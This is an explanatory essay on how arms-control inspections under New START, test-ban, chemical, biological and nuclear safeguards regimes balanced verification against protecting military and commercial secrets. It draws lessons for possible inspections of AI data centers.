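New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two inspections, at places with only undeployed weapons, such as storage and repair sites.

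The host supplied diagrams of these sites in advance. For a silo base, the diagram showed each silo, the maintenance facility and the main roads between them. A separate diagram of the maintenance facility marked the boundary within which inspectors could search. The host had to include every building meant for the declared weapons within this boundary, but could leave out other parts of the base, such as an unrelated laboratory.

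The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* set out the timing and rules of a visit in detail. Once American inspectors had landed in Russia and named a silo base, the Russians had an hour to restrict activity there. They could not take out a missile, or any closed vehicle large enough to hide one, and they could not open silo doors or start adding or removing warheads.

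The inspectors then chose a missile. They used a Russian-supplied satellite receiver to compare the silo's position with the declared coordinates. They watched the door open from a spot their escort chose, normally within 50 meters. From then on they could keep the top of the silo in view, and the escort had to show them that nothing coming or going contained a warhead.

The Russian crew could prepare the missile out of the inspectors' sight. For example, they might remove the front section and drive it to a closed room while the inspectors followed. The inspectors could first search the room for other warheads, then watch or seal its exits. Inside, the crew covered the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

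These covers could be hard or soft. Hard covers had a fixed shape, which inspectors could measure before the crew put them on. Soft covers had no fixed shape, except for a stiff part that protected the tip, and inspectors could see only their general form in advance. With either kind, inspectors had to be able to tell how many cones were underneath. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to count the cones from no more than five meters away.

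Sometimes the front section also carried objects that were not warheads. The host had to prove this, and it could choose to do so with a neutron detector. The crew could move the object at least 50 meters from the warheads and measure it there. Some neutrons are always present, so the test began with two background readings, taken away from the missile and averaged. If the average was B, the object passed when its own reading was no higher than

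B + 4√B.

With a background of 100 counts, for example, the limit was 100 + (4 × 10) = 140. Counts that average 100 usually vary by about 10 by chance, so a harmless object would very rarely exceed 140. If the object stayed on the missile during the measurement, the Russians could put up shields to block neutrons from the real warheads from reaching the detector.

Inspectors counted every covered cone as a warhead, so nobody had to prove that the cones contained real ones. If one of four cones was a dummy, it still used up part of the host's allowance. The host needed proof only for a claim that would lower the count. This is why such a simple check could work without exposing a warhead's shape or materials.

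Inspectors still learned things that would be useful in a war. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that the number of warheads had to be evident despite the covers. A military planner could use those numbers to decide which missiles to destroy first. Each missile also had a permanent serial number, so inspectors could recognize it on later visits and gradually learn how the other side moved and maintained its force. Both governments accepted these disclosures in exchange for an accurate count.

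New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

### Why the locations were tolerable to share

Two nuclear rivals gave each other maps of their missile bases. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses this example to argue that states could also agree to disclose where their data centers are.

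The maps revealed less than they appear to, because silos are large, take a long time to build and cannot move, and both countries had photographed them from space for decades. The treaties protected that photography. In the database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used, ten agreements or parts of agreements forbid interference with a rival's own monitoring and seven prohibit concealment, all of them bilateral. So the other side usually already knew about a silo before it was declared. The inspectors' own position check was also rough. A reading passed if it was within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, which is about 370 meters in latitude. The check confirmed that they were at the right silo but was of little help in aiming at it.

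The treaty did not disclose the locations that had to stay secret to keep the weapons safe. A silo is protected by its thick walls and by the enemy's fear of retaliation from missiles it cannot find, which are carried on submarines and trucks. For a submarine base, the diagrams showed the piers and the waters within five kilometers of them, but not where the submarines went on patrol. For truck-mounted missiles, they showed the garrison and its roads, but not the hiding places in the countryside. An agreement that required the live position of every submarine would have been far more dangerous to the host, even though it too would have disclosed only locations.

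Large data centers are as hard to hide as missile silos. Whether their owners also have a backup that is hard to find, as some nuclear powers do with missile submarines, depends on what the data centers are running.

Data from missile test flights were more sensitive. During a test, a missile radios measurements to its engineers, such as its acceleration and when each stage drops away. These data, called telemetry, can help a rival estimate the missile's range and how much weight it can carry. Outsiders can get some of this information by tracking the flight with radar, but the missile's own measurements are better, and encryption can keep them secret.

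The first START treaty limited the total weight that each side's missiles could carry, so the two countries needed telemetry to check compliance. They exchanged recordings and largely stopped encrypting the data. New START had no such limit, so the two governments no longer needed telemetry to check compliance, and they withheld most of it. The US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) described the exchange under the new treaty as a "transparency measure", separate from the inspections. Each side shared data from no more than five launches a year and chose the launches itself.

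### Three inspections or seven

Nuclear tests posed a different problem, because inspectors might not know where to go. In the early 1960s, seismologists outside the Soviet Union recorded many small tremors inside it that could have been earthquakes or underground explosions. The United States wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of some of these tremors.

In the end, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections to allow. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three a year. American negotiators, who had recently been asking for eight to ten, lowered their request to seven, but the two governments never agreed on a number.

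Suppose instruments recorded 50 unexplained events in a year, one of which was a secret test. If inspectors chose events at random, seven visits would give them a 14% chance of inspecting the test, and three visits a 6% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by starting with the most suspicious events. Still, most events would have gone unvisited under either offer, so inspections could only have worked by making a country afraid to cheat. It is hard to say that seven visits would have done this and three would not.

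In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect such tests from outside its rivals' borders. The treaty did not ban underground tests, the only kind for which the Americans insisted on inspections, and testing moved underground.

### Measuring an explosion from close by

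By the 1980s the dispute was about the size of underground tests. The 1974 limit was 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) cites the State Department's view that U.S. seismic estimates, made from a distance, were accurate to within a factor of two 95% of the time for Soviet tests near the limit. A 150-kiloton test might therefore be estimated at anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotons.

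Lamb calculates that even with this uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test, twice the limit, had only one chance in 40 of appearing legal, and two such tests had one chance in 1,600 of both appearing legal. Better seismic methods could already reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and to 1.3 if scientists could calibrate their instruments for the rock at the Soviet test site.

The Reagan administration considered remote methods inadequate and wanted to measure Soviet tests at the test site. Its preferred technique used a cable in a hole near the bomb. Electrical pulses travel down the cable and bounce back from the end. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes more and more of the cable, so each pulse returns sooner than the last. The change in return time shows how fast the shock is moving, and in a given type of rock, a larger explosion produces a faster shock. The State Department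 expected the technique to measure an explosion's size to within a factor of 1.3 at the main Soviet site, which was no better than calibrated seismology.

The cable brought the monitoring side very close to the device. Lamb describes several ways in which it could learn too much:

- Drilling the holes and installing the bomb took eight to ten weeks, and the foreign team would be at the test site throughout, watching the preparations.
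- The team had to examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb and its instruments, because the canister's size and shape could distort the shock wave. For some experimental weapons, this could reveal part of the design.
- The explosion produced a burst of electromagnetic energy, which the cable could pick up. A detailed analysis of that burst would reveal how the device was built and how well it worked.

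A third method, in which chemists estimate an explosion's size from its radioactive debris, would have been even worse for secrecy because the debris also carries information about the bomb's design. Governments did not usually consider this method for monitoring each other.

Each of the cable's risks had a partial remedy. Engineers could build recorders that did not pick up the sensitive part of the signal, and put them in metal enclosures that blocked it. The two sides could also use the cable only for the largest tests. The US government studied the likely effects on its own site in Nevada and concluded it could accept Soviet visitors. Lamb notes that the difficulty was greatest for tests of nuclear directed-energy weapons, which used larger and more complicated equipment.

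### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods of measuring a nuclear explosion. Twenty experts from each country toured the other's test site in January. The two governments then agreed on the terms of a Joint Verification Experiment, which filled 105 single-spaced pages, including an annex. Each country would explode one nuclear bomb at its own site while the other measured the explosion with cables in the ground and seismic stations farther away. Each also handed over seismic records and estimated yields for five of its past tests.

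The Soviets originally suggested that each country bring its own bomb to the other's site. The visitors would then have known the expected yield from the bomb's design and could have judged both methods against it. Instead, each country exploded its own bomb at home, which let it keep the design to itself. Without an independent figure for the yield, the two sides agreed to treat the measurement from the cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield, which made the experiment a weaker test of the cable method.

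The American explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the Soviet one followed in September at the test site near Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan. According to the press reports that Lamb cites, American experts expected Kearsarge to yield about 140 kilotons. Seismic data were consistent with that estimate. But one of the two American cable measurements was slightly above the legal limit of 150 kilotons, and the other was slightly above 160.

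If the yield was 140 kilotons and the cables were as accurate as the State Department claimed, the chance of getting two readings that high was about 1 in 300. The US Department of Energy reportedly decided to analyze the debris to find out what had happened. One explosion cannot settle which method is better, but this one shows that the more intrusive measurement was not automatically more reliable, even at the United States' own test site.

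The visits still had diplomatic value. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new rules that allowed on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and the 1974 treaty came into force.

### Searching for a test that has already happened

A complete ban on tests requires a different kind of inspection, because a country testing in secret will not invite inspectors to lay a cable. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies first on a worldwide network of sensors, with 337 facilities planned. If the sensors detect something suspicious, a member can ask for inspectors to visit the area. The treaty is not in force, so nobody has yet carried out a real inspection under it.

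The treaty's protocol is nevertheless a detailed example of managed access. At least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve an inspection. Up to 40 inspectors could then search an area of no more than 1,000 square kilometers for as long as 130 days. They would start with methods such as visual searches, radiation measurements and listening for aftershocks. They could later use ground-penetrating radar and other underground surveys, but would need further approval to drill.

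The host could close off sites of up to four square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total, or 5% of the largest possible inspection area. If the inspectors showed that they needed to enter one, the host could cover sensitive equipment and limit what they measured there. It could also restrict radiation measurements and samples to whatever was relevant to the inspection. Those restrictions matter at old test sites, where a full analysis of the debris left by decades of legal explosions could reveal bomb designs unrelated to the suspected violation.

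These rules depend on the evidence lasting until inspectors arrive. Aftershocks fade and some radioactive gases decay within weeks, but an underground cavity remains.

### What stayed closed

The missile and test-ban agreements gave inspectors no right to tour the laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. At Votkinsk, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile plant. They could learn how many missiles came out, but they couldn't learn how workers made them because they had no right to see the assembly line.

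Warhead design was the most carefully protected secret. A leaked design could help a rival build a smaller or more powerful bomb, or help a country without nuclear weapons build its first. Neither superpower wanted more countries to have the bomb, so both had a reason to keep designs secret even if they had trusted each other. Engineers have since developed devices meant to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design, but inspectors under these treaties did not use them.

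The negotiators mostly avoided the problem by limiting things other than warheads. The INF Treaty banned missiles and launchers, which inspectors could measure with a tape. Before a crew destroyed the front section of a missile, its owner could remove the guidance equipment and the nuclear device, which it kept. The inspectors then watched the crew saw up or blow up the empty casing.

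## What did inspections expose at chemical and uranium enrichment plants?

American inspectors at Votkinsk could stay outside the missile plant because every missile had to come out through the gate. A chemical plant is harder to check from the gate because the same steel vessels can make a pesticide one month and an ingredient of nerve gas the next, and both leave in ordinary drums. International inspectors go inside, so they see pipes, gauges and control panels that a company may have spent years perfecting. Uranium enrichment plants pose a similar problem with one machine, the centrifuge, whose design is worth money to a competitor and could help a country build a bomb.

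### Which chemical plants must admit inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention are not making or storing banned chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients also have legal uses, so OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and sets stricter rules for the more dangerous ones.

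Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and the chemicals most closely related to them. They have almost no peaceful uses, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. For example, ink makers use thiodiglycol, which a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step. Companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in huge quantities. One of these, phosgene, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The rules also cover plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk, because their owners might be able to convert the plants to make weapons.

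| Chemicals | Site must be declared above | Site can be inspected above | Minimum notice | Maximum visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g a year (any amount for work on protection) | Every declared site | Set site by site | Set site by site |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration level | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
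| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year (30 tonnes for some chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine) | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

For the last two groups, the OPCW picks sites at random, with some weight for geography and risk. If a country has declared N of these sites, the most inspections it can receive in a year is whichever is lower:

3 + 0.05N, or 20.

A country with 100 sites can receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 sites at most 20, so the average site in the larger country would be inspected about once in 50 years. Routine visits this rare carry very little risk of exposure for a company, but they are also unlikely to catch one that cheats.

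According to Diplomat Magazine, the OPCW used to carry out 241 industry inspections a year, and more than 80 member states had plants that qualified for inspection. The number of inspections has since fallen. In its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (March 2026), the UK government called for "restoring 241 industry inspections". Visiting each of the 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's database every month would take 1,188 visits a year, almost five times the OPCW's old total.

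### What the paperwork gives away

Before any inspector arrives, companies report to their government, which passes the information to the OPCW. For a Schedule 2 site, this includes the owner, the address, the building, the plant's capacity, and how much of each chemical the site made, used, imported and exported. The company must forecast next year's production, including the months when it expects to run. It must also state what the chemical is for, whether it goes to another manufacturer or a trader, and which countries it ships to. A competitor with this information could work out the company's market share and learn of an expansion in advance.

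Other governments can ask for a list of Schedule 2 sites with the owners, addresses, main activities and names of the chemicals, but the list omits capacity, quantities and purposes.

Companies that make Schedule 3 chemicals report their production as a range, even to the OPCW. A plant that makes 11,000 tonnes and one that makes 99,000 tonnes both report "10,000 to 100,000 tonnes". The ranges still show which plants are subject to inspection, because one of the boundaries, 200 tonnes, is also the level at which inspections begin. AI developers could report the size of their training runs in ranges too, as long as one boundary matched the agreement's threshold.

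### What an inspector could learn inside

At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors check that there are no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that output matches the declaration, and that nobody has diverted chemicals to weapons. They may look at where raw materials arrive, the pipes and flow meters leading to the reaction vessels, the control equipment, and the storage and waste treatment areas. They may also read relevant records and take samples.

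On such a tour, a knowledgeable visitor could learn the raw materials from the deliveries, their proportions from the flow meters, and perhaps the temperature and pressure from the control panel. By-products in the waste are clues to the reaction and its efficiency, and the area for rejected product gives some idea of how often batches fail. Shipping records can identify customers.

Inspectors have the right to examine reaction vessels only from the outside. Companies often most want to hide what happens inside, including the choice of catalyst (a substance that speeds up the reaction). At Schedule 3 plants, inspectors see records only if the host state agrees that this would help.

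Inspectors mainly need to know which chemicals are present, not how good a process is. The host can limit the analysis of a sample to checking for chemicals on the schedules or their breakdown products. The OPCW's instruments have a "blinded" mode for this. The software compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so the company's own product remains unidentified.

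Inspectors can recognize a banned chemical by its structure, but they have no equivalent way to recognize a secret training run, because the same calculation would be legal if the developer had declared it.

### Covers, locked papers and silent inspectors

The Convention's rules on managed access list several ways to protect unrelated secrets. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
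- cover equipment and displays, including computers;
- log off computer systems and turn off instruments that show data;
- let inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings instead of entering them all;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

A host that blocks the view must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is not hiding a violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Logging off the computers is an easy precaution at a chemical plant, where they control the process, but inspectors at a data center are there to check the computers themselves.

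Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, inspectors may ask only for information they need and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Their reports may contain only facts about compliance. The OPCW can keep photographs and plans locked up at the plant instead of taking them to The Hague. Inspectors must keep what they learn secret even after they leave the job, and the secrecy agreements they sign run for five years after they leave.

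These rules depend on people keeping quiet. If an OPCW employee talks, the director-general can discipline them and, in a serious case, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the Annex frees the OPCW from any liability, so a company whose valuable process leaks cannot recover its losses from the OPCW. American law partly fills this gap by letting companies seek compensation from their own government.

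### Why chemical companies agreed

Chemical companies helped shape these rules. During the 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, advised negotiators on what inspectors would need to see and what companies needed to keep confidential. Companies also opened their plants for trial inspections, including an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia in 1989. Britain practiced challenge inspections at its own military sites, which helped its officials develop managed access. By the time governments signed the Convention in 1993, they and the companies had tried many of the procedures.

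The companies also had a commercial reason to accept inspections that might expose trade secrets, because without the treaty they were certain to lose customers. Three years after the Convention took effect, its members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. In the Senate's 1997 ratification debate, supporters warned that staying out would cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales, according to the Congressional Record.

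### The limits the United States wrote for itself

The United States ratified the Convention in 1997, but Congress added restrictions of its own. The U.S. Code's *Title 22* sets out the procedure for inspecting an American plant:

- An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons.
- Unless the Convention requires it, the inspection may not cover research, patents, prices, finances, personnel, or sales and marketing data other than shipments.
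- The company decides whether its own staff or the inspectors take a sample.
- No sample taken in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.

The law also bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency from the inspections. Companies evidently worried about American regulators as well as foreign spies, since a regulator might notice a violation unrelated to chemical weapons.

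The U.S. Senate (1997) made a ban on exporting samples a condition of ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a presidential message printed by the U.S. Congress certified it. Besides showing whether a banned chemical is present, a sample may contain impurities that indicate which raw materials and catalyst a company used. Once the sample is in a foreign laboratory, nobody from the company can see which tests the staff run. The drawback of the ban is that other countries have to trust an analysis done at the plant or in the accused country.

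Another provision of the U.S. Code lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The Convention doesn't give host countries this right. They may manage inspectors' access to protect national security, but they must still let inspectors in and may not use these protections to hide a violation.

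Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* warned that other countries would use American exemptions to justify their own refusals to allow challenge inspections or the export of samples. That would hurt the United States, which also wants to inspect other countries. Yet Congress wrote these exemptions even though the chemical industry supported the treaty and the United States had already agreed to destroy the weapons it covered. Congress would probably want exemptions at least as broad for AI, where the United States wants to keep its lead.

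### The inspection nobody has requested

Challenge inspections were supposed to catch what routine visits miss. Any member country can accuse another and name a site anywhere in the accused country's territory, whether or not the site makes declared chemicals. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, that treaty's own council would have to vote for an inspection before it could start.

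The inspectors cannot be citizens of the accusing country or the host. The accusing country may send an observer if the host agrees, and the observer can stay in touch with that country's embassy throughout the visit. The observer could therefore immediately pass on any secret that managed access fails to protect.

The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It can then take up to 108 hours to give access within the requested perimeter while the two sides negotiate over boundaries and covers. Someone with something to hide may have five days to remove it:

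12 + 108 = 120 hours.

In the meantime, inspectors can watch the exits, photograph traffic and collect air and soil samples from a strip up to 50 meters wide around the site. These precautions make sense for chemicals, because it is hard to remove every trace of a nerve agent from a plant and its surroundings. They would do little at a data center, where an operator could stop a training run and delete the files without moving anything off the site.

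Gade (2013), who was a chief inspector at the OPCW for nearly a decade, considers challenge inspections the most significant part of the Convention. But no member had requested one when Greengarden (2020) called the idea "uncharted territory" in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. None is publicly known to have taken place since.

Countries have not requested these inspections even when they suspected violations. Greengarden begins with the 2018 attack on Douma, in Syria, which killed about 43 people and which the OPCW investigated through a fact-finding mission instead. Countries may hold back because an accusation can damage relations, and because they would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. Nobody knows whether managed access would work when the host is hostile and the inspectors expect to find a violation, because all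 the evidence from chemical plants comes from routine visits and rehearsals.

### Why the biological weapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. By spring 2001 they had a draft that would have required governments to declare biodefense programs, high-security laboratories and some production plants. Inspectors would have made short visits to randomly selected declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

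American drug companies opposed the random visits. Many drugs come from a microbe or a line of cells that a company has spent years selecting or engineering. While a sample from a chemical reactor may contain clues to a process, one from a fermenter may contain the organism that makes the product, and a competitor could grow a new stock from a few living cells. The companies also worried that investors might react to news of a germ weapons inspection before hearing that inspectors had found no weapons.

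The same worry applies to model weights, which a thief can also copy whole. Someone who stole information from most chemical plants would still have to build a plant to use it.

Several governments held trial visits in the 1990s. Canada and the Netherlands ran a joint one at a vaccine plant, and Britain and Brazil ran one a few years later. The teams generally found that they could judge whether a site's work matched its stated purpose while companies protected their strains and recipes by limiting samples and showing only parts of their records.

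These trials showed more about whether a site could protect its secrets during an inspection than about whether inspectors could detect a violation. The hosts were volunteers with no violations to hide, and a legitimate vaccine plant can make a dangerous microbe one week and sterilize its equipment the next. The evidence on secrecy was also limited, because no one on the teams was trying to steal a strain.

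In July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol. Protecting business secrets was one reason. The Bush administration also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, would expose American biodefense work, and would weaken controls on exports of dangerous materials and equipment.

The concern about biodefense was at least partly real. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the US government had been running secret projects, including one in which a team bought ordinary equipment and built a small plant that could have produced germ weapons. The projects were meant to study the threat, but an inspector might have mistaken them for a weapons program. American companies' objections therefore happened to suit their government's interest in protecting its own secrets, so it is hard to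 tell how far the companies could have blocked the protocol on their own.

Chemical companies had more reason to accept inspections than drug companies did. They stood to lose export markets if their country stayed out of the treaty, and inspectors could answer the main question at their plants by testing for known chemicals. Drug companies faced no comparable trade penalty, and a test for microbes could mean handing over their most valuable asset.

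### The secret inside a centrifuge

Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Most nuclear power stations need 3% to 5%, and bomb makers prefer about 90%. In a centrifuge plant, uranium enters tall cylinders as a gas and is spun very fast. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving a little more uranium-235 near the center. One machine raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so operators connect thousands by pipe into groups called cascades.

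A centrifuge's rotor, the part that spins, has to be light, strong and almost perfectly balanced. Its material, length, speed and bearings determine how much uranium each machine can enrich before it breaks, which largely determines the costs of a company selling reactor fuel. A government that wants a bomb can use the same design to build a plant small enough to hide, since centrifuges need relatively little space and electricity.

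In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons program. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan got the designs through his job, not an inspection, but the damage from his leak explains why Urenco's owners were wary of letting more people into the plant.

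### Counting uranium without seeing the machines

The IAEA began with a method that keeps inspectors away from most of the technology. A country without nuclear weapons declares what nuclear material it has and where. The plant's operator keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out, and inspectors check them by counting and weighing containers and measuring their contents. Inspectors use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits.

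Inspectors do not have to measure every container. If someone has tampered with a share f of them, and inspectors choose n at random from a large stock, the chance of picking at least one bad container is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^n.

To have a 90% chance of finding a bad container, inspectors need 22 measurements if 10% of the containers are bad and about 230 if 1% are. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material. It uses quick measurements of many containers to look for large thefts from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to look for small thefts from many.

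The accounts show how much a plant produces and may show how busy it is, which would interest a competitor. They do not show how the centrifuges work. The standard safeguards agreement, quoted by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), requires the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets".

Countries nevertheless argued over the details, and Baker's account suggests that they argued hardest where they had the most to lose. Japan wanted especially strict rules against disclosure by inspectors. Large uranium producers opposed checks on mines and ore processing. Countries leading in AI might likewise accept inspections of chips more readily than inspections of the work in which they are ahead.

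### Two hours at the cascade hall door

Inspectors who checked only the declared uranium entering and leaving an enrichment plant might miss two kinds of cheating. The operator could rearrange the pipes inside to enrich some of that uranium to bomb grade, or feed in undeclared uranium.

The operators of Urenco's plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, refused to let inspectors in. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, from the American government laboratory PNNL, includes the recollections of a former IAEA negotiator who dealt with the dispute. He says that if inspectors stayed outside, they could not assure anyone that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

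Disagreement, mainly over access to sensitive areas, held up a standard approach to inspecting enrichment plants for more than a decade. In the early 1980s, the three Urenco countries, the United States, Japan and Australia began working on one with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses British, German and American government documents to trace how the countries settled the question.

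The three Urenco partners could hardly agree. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for the Almelo plant. Walker concludes that the partnership slowed the talks but was still worth having, because sharing enrichment technology within a joint company also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

The six countries settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors could ask to enter the cascade hall without warning, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. They would do this four to twelve times a year at a plant of the size then common. Inside, they followed an agreed route and looked for unexpected pipes, valves or containers. They could also test whether the gas in a pipe was too highly enriched, but they could not see the rotors, which stayed inside their casings.

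The two-hour delay was a compromise that gave the operator time to cover anything sensitive, but not enough time to re-pipe the cascades and remove the evidence. An operator of AI chips could switch workloads well within two hours, so the same delay would make a data center visit much less useful.

Baker cites centrifuge plants as evidence that states will accept inspectors and cameras close to very sensitive technology if there are enough precautions, and the plants do show that this is possible. But the six countries were friendly with one another, and most of them were trying to build or protect the same kind of business. They still needed years to agree on letting inspectors walk through one hall. The United States and China would start with much less trust.

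### Looking for what nobody declared

The original agreements had a bigger gap in their coverage of sites outside the declared plants. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly working toward a bomb, partly in buildings next to those the IAEA was visiting. They had found no sign of this work in the accounts for the declared material.

In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger arrangement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that join it must report more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, and they can ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere else. If the host cannot provide access to one of those other locations, it must try to satisfy the inspectors another way, for example at a neighboring site.

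Governments worried that the protocol meant a wider range of companies might be inspected. Some doubted that their constitutions would let them open private property to inspectors. Others asked for a minimum notice period because the officials escorting the inspectors might not have keys to the building. The IAEA's members accepted the protocol only after Iraq had shown what the older system could miss. More than half of the countries without nuclear weapons have since joined, but the IAEA cannot force the rest to.

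The IAEA also relies heavily on national intelligence agencies for tips on where to look. An inspectorate for AI would probably need similar tips to find undeclared data centers. The states it inspects would then have to consider that a rival's spies might have prompted a request to visit a particular building.

### Why nuclear powers opened their own plants

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States was already known to have thousands of them, so inspecting its civilian plants would reveal little about whether it was a nuclear power. Yet the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, and the other three recognized nuclear powers later made their own offers.

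The nuclear powers offered to accept inspections mainly to reassure their commercial rivals. Countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that they alone would bear the cost of inspections and the risk of industrial spying, while American and British companies sold reactors and fuel without either. Baker reports that the offer was critical in easing these fears. The nuclear powers made similar offers three decades later, when the IAEA negotiated the Additional Protocol.

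The offers were a smaller sacrifice than they sound, because they left out military sites and the IAEA has chosen to inspect only a few of the listed plants, since it needs its inspectors elsewhere. Still, the commitment continues, and a protocol between Britain and the IAEA, published by the UK government (2024), again mentions the need to protect "commercial, technological and industrial secrets".

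AI offers fewer opportunities for this kind of gesture. The nuclear powers could open a civilian fuel plant to inspectors because they did their weapons work elsewhere. Civilian and military work are harder to separate in a data center that serves both the public and an army.

### Have the inspectors kept the secrets?

In *The Evolution of IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA (1998) reported that it had handled a great deal of confidential information since 1970 with no substantiated case of unauthorized disclosure. According to the passage that Baker quotes, no government with inspected plants had complained of such a disclosure either.

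That is an impressive record for 28 years of visits to commercial plants, but the IAEA was reporting on itself, and undetected spying produces no complaints. An inspector might remember a useful detail and mention it years later without anyone tracing it back. The claim is also old, and Iran has since repeatedly accused the IAEA of letting confidential information about the country's nuclear program reach outsiders. However, those accusations concern a suspected weapons program rather than a stolen manufacturing process, and Iran had its own reasons for discrediting the inspectors.

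In 2020, after internal documents appeared in public, OPCW investigators confirmed that two former officials had breached confidentiality by mishandling information about the Douma inquiry. The documents concerned whether the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, not any company's processes. The two men disagreed with the inquiry's conclusions and believed they had a good reason to speak, and their secrecy agreements did not stop them.

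## Why did governments refuse or accept foreign inspectors in the past?

Governments that refuse inspectors rarely say which secret they are protecting, but historians can sometimes find out later from cabinet papers, captured recordings and memoirs. Such records exist for three disputes: Britain's refusal of inspections between the world wars, Iraq's obstruction of United Nations inspectors in the 1990s, and the Soviet Union's long refusal of American inspectors, which ended in 1987.

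### The bare cupboard

After the First World War the great powers discussed limits on navies, armies and air forces, but agreed only on navies. The Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships, and did not provide for inspections. As Coe and Vaynman explain, shipyards took years to build a battleship, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would notice any serious violation. Britain's Admiralty, which ran the navy, thought inspectors would add nothing.

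Armies and air forces were harder to check from outside. A country with conscription could quickly call up trained men, and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections because it wanted proof that Germany was staying weak. The Allies had already sent inspectors to supervise Germany's disarmament after the war, and Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought this had worked. Keiger (2006) is more critical, arguing that Germany could defy the inspectors because they lacked intelligence sources of their own.

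Cabinet papers show why Britain refused to be inspected. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". Britain could tolerate the shortage only while other countries didn't know about it. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, called the problem the "bareness of the cupboard".

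British ministers worried about how allies, as well as enemies, would react to what inspectors found. In the 1925 Locarno Treaty, Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked. If inspectors had seen how small Britain's weapons stocks were, France would have had reason to doubt that promise, and the alliances that depended on it might have weakened. A government can therefore want to hide its weakness even when it has nothing worth copying. A country with fewer working AI chips than its rivals believe would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

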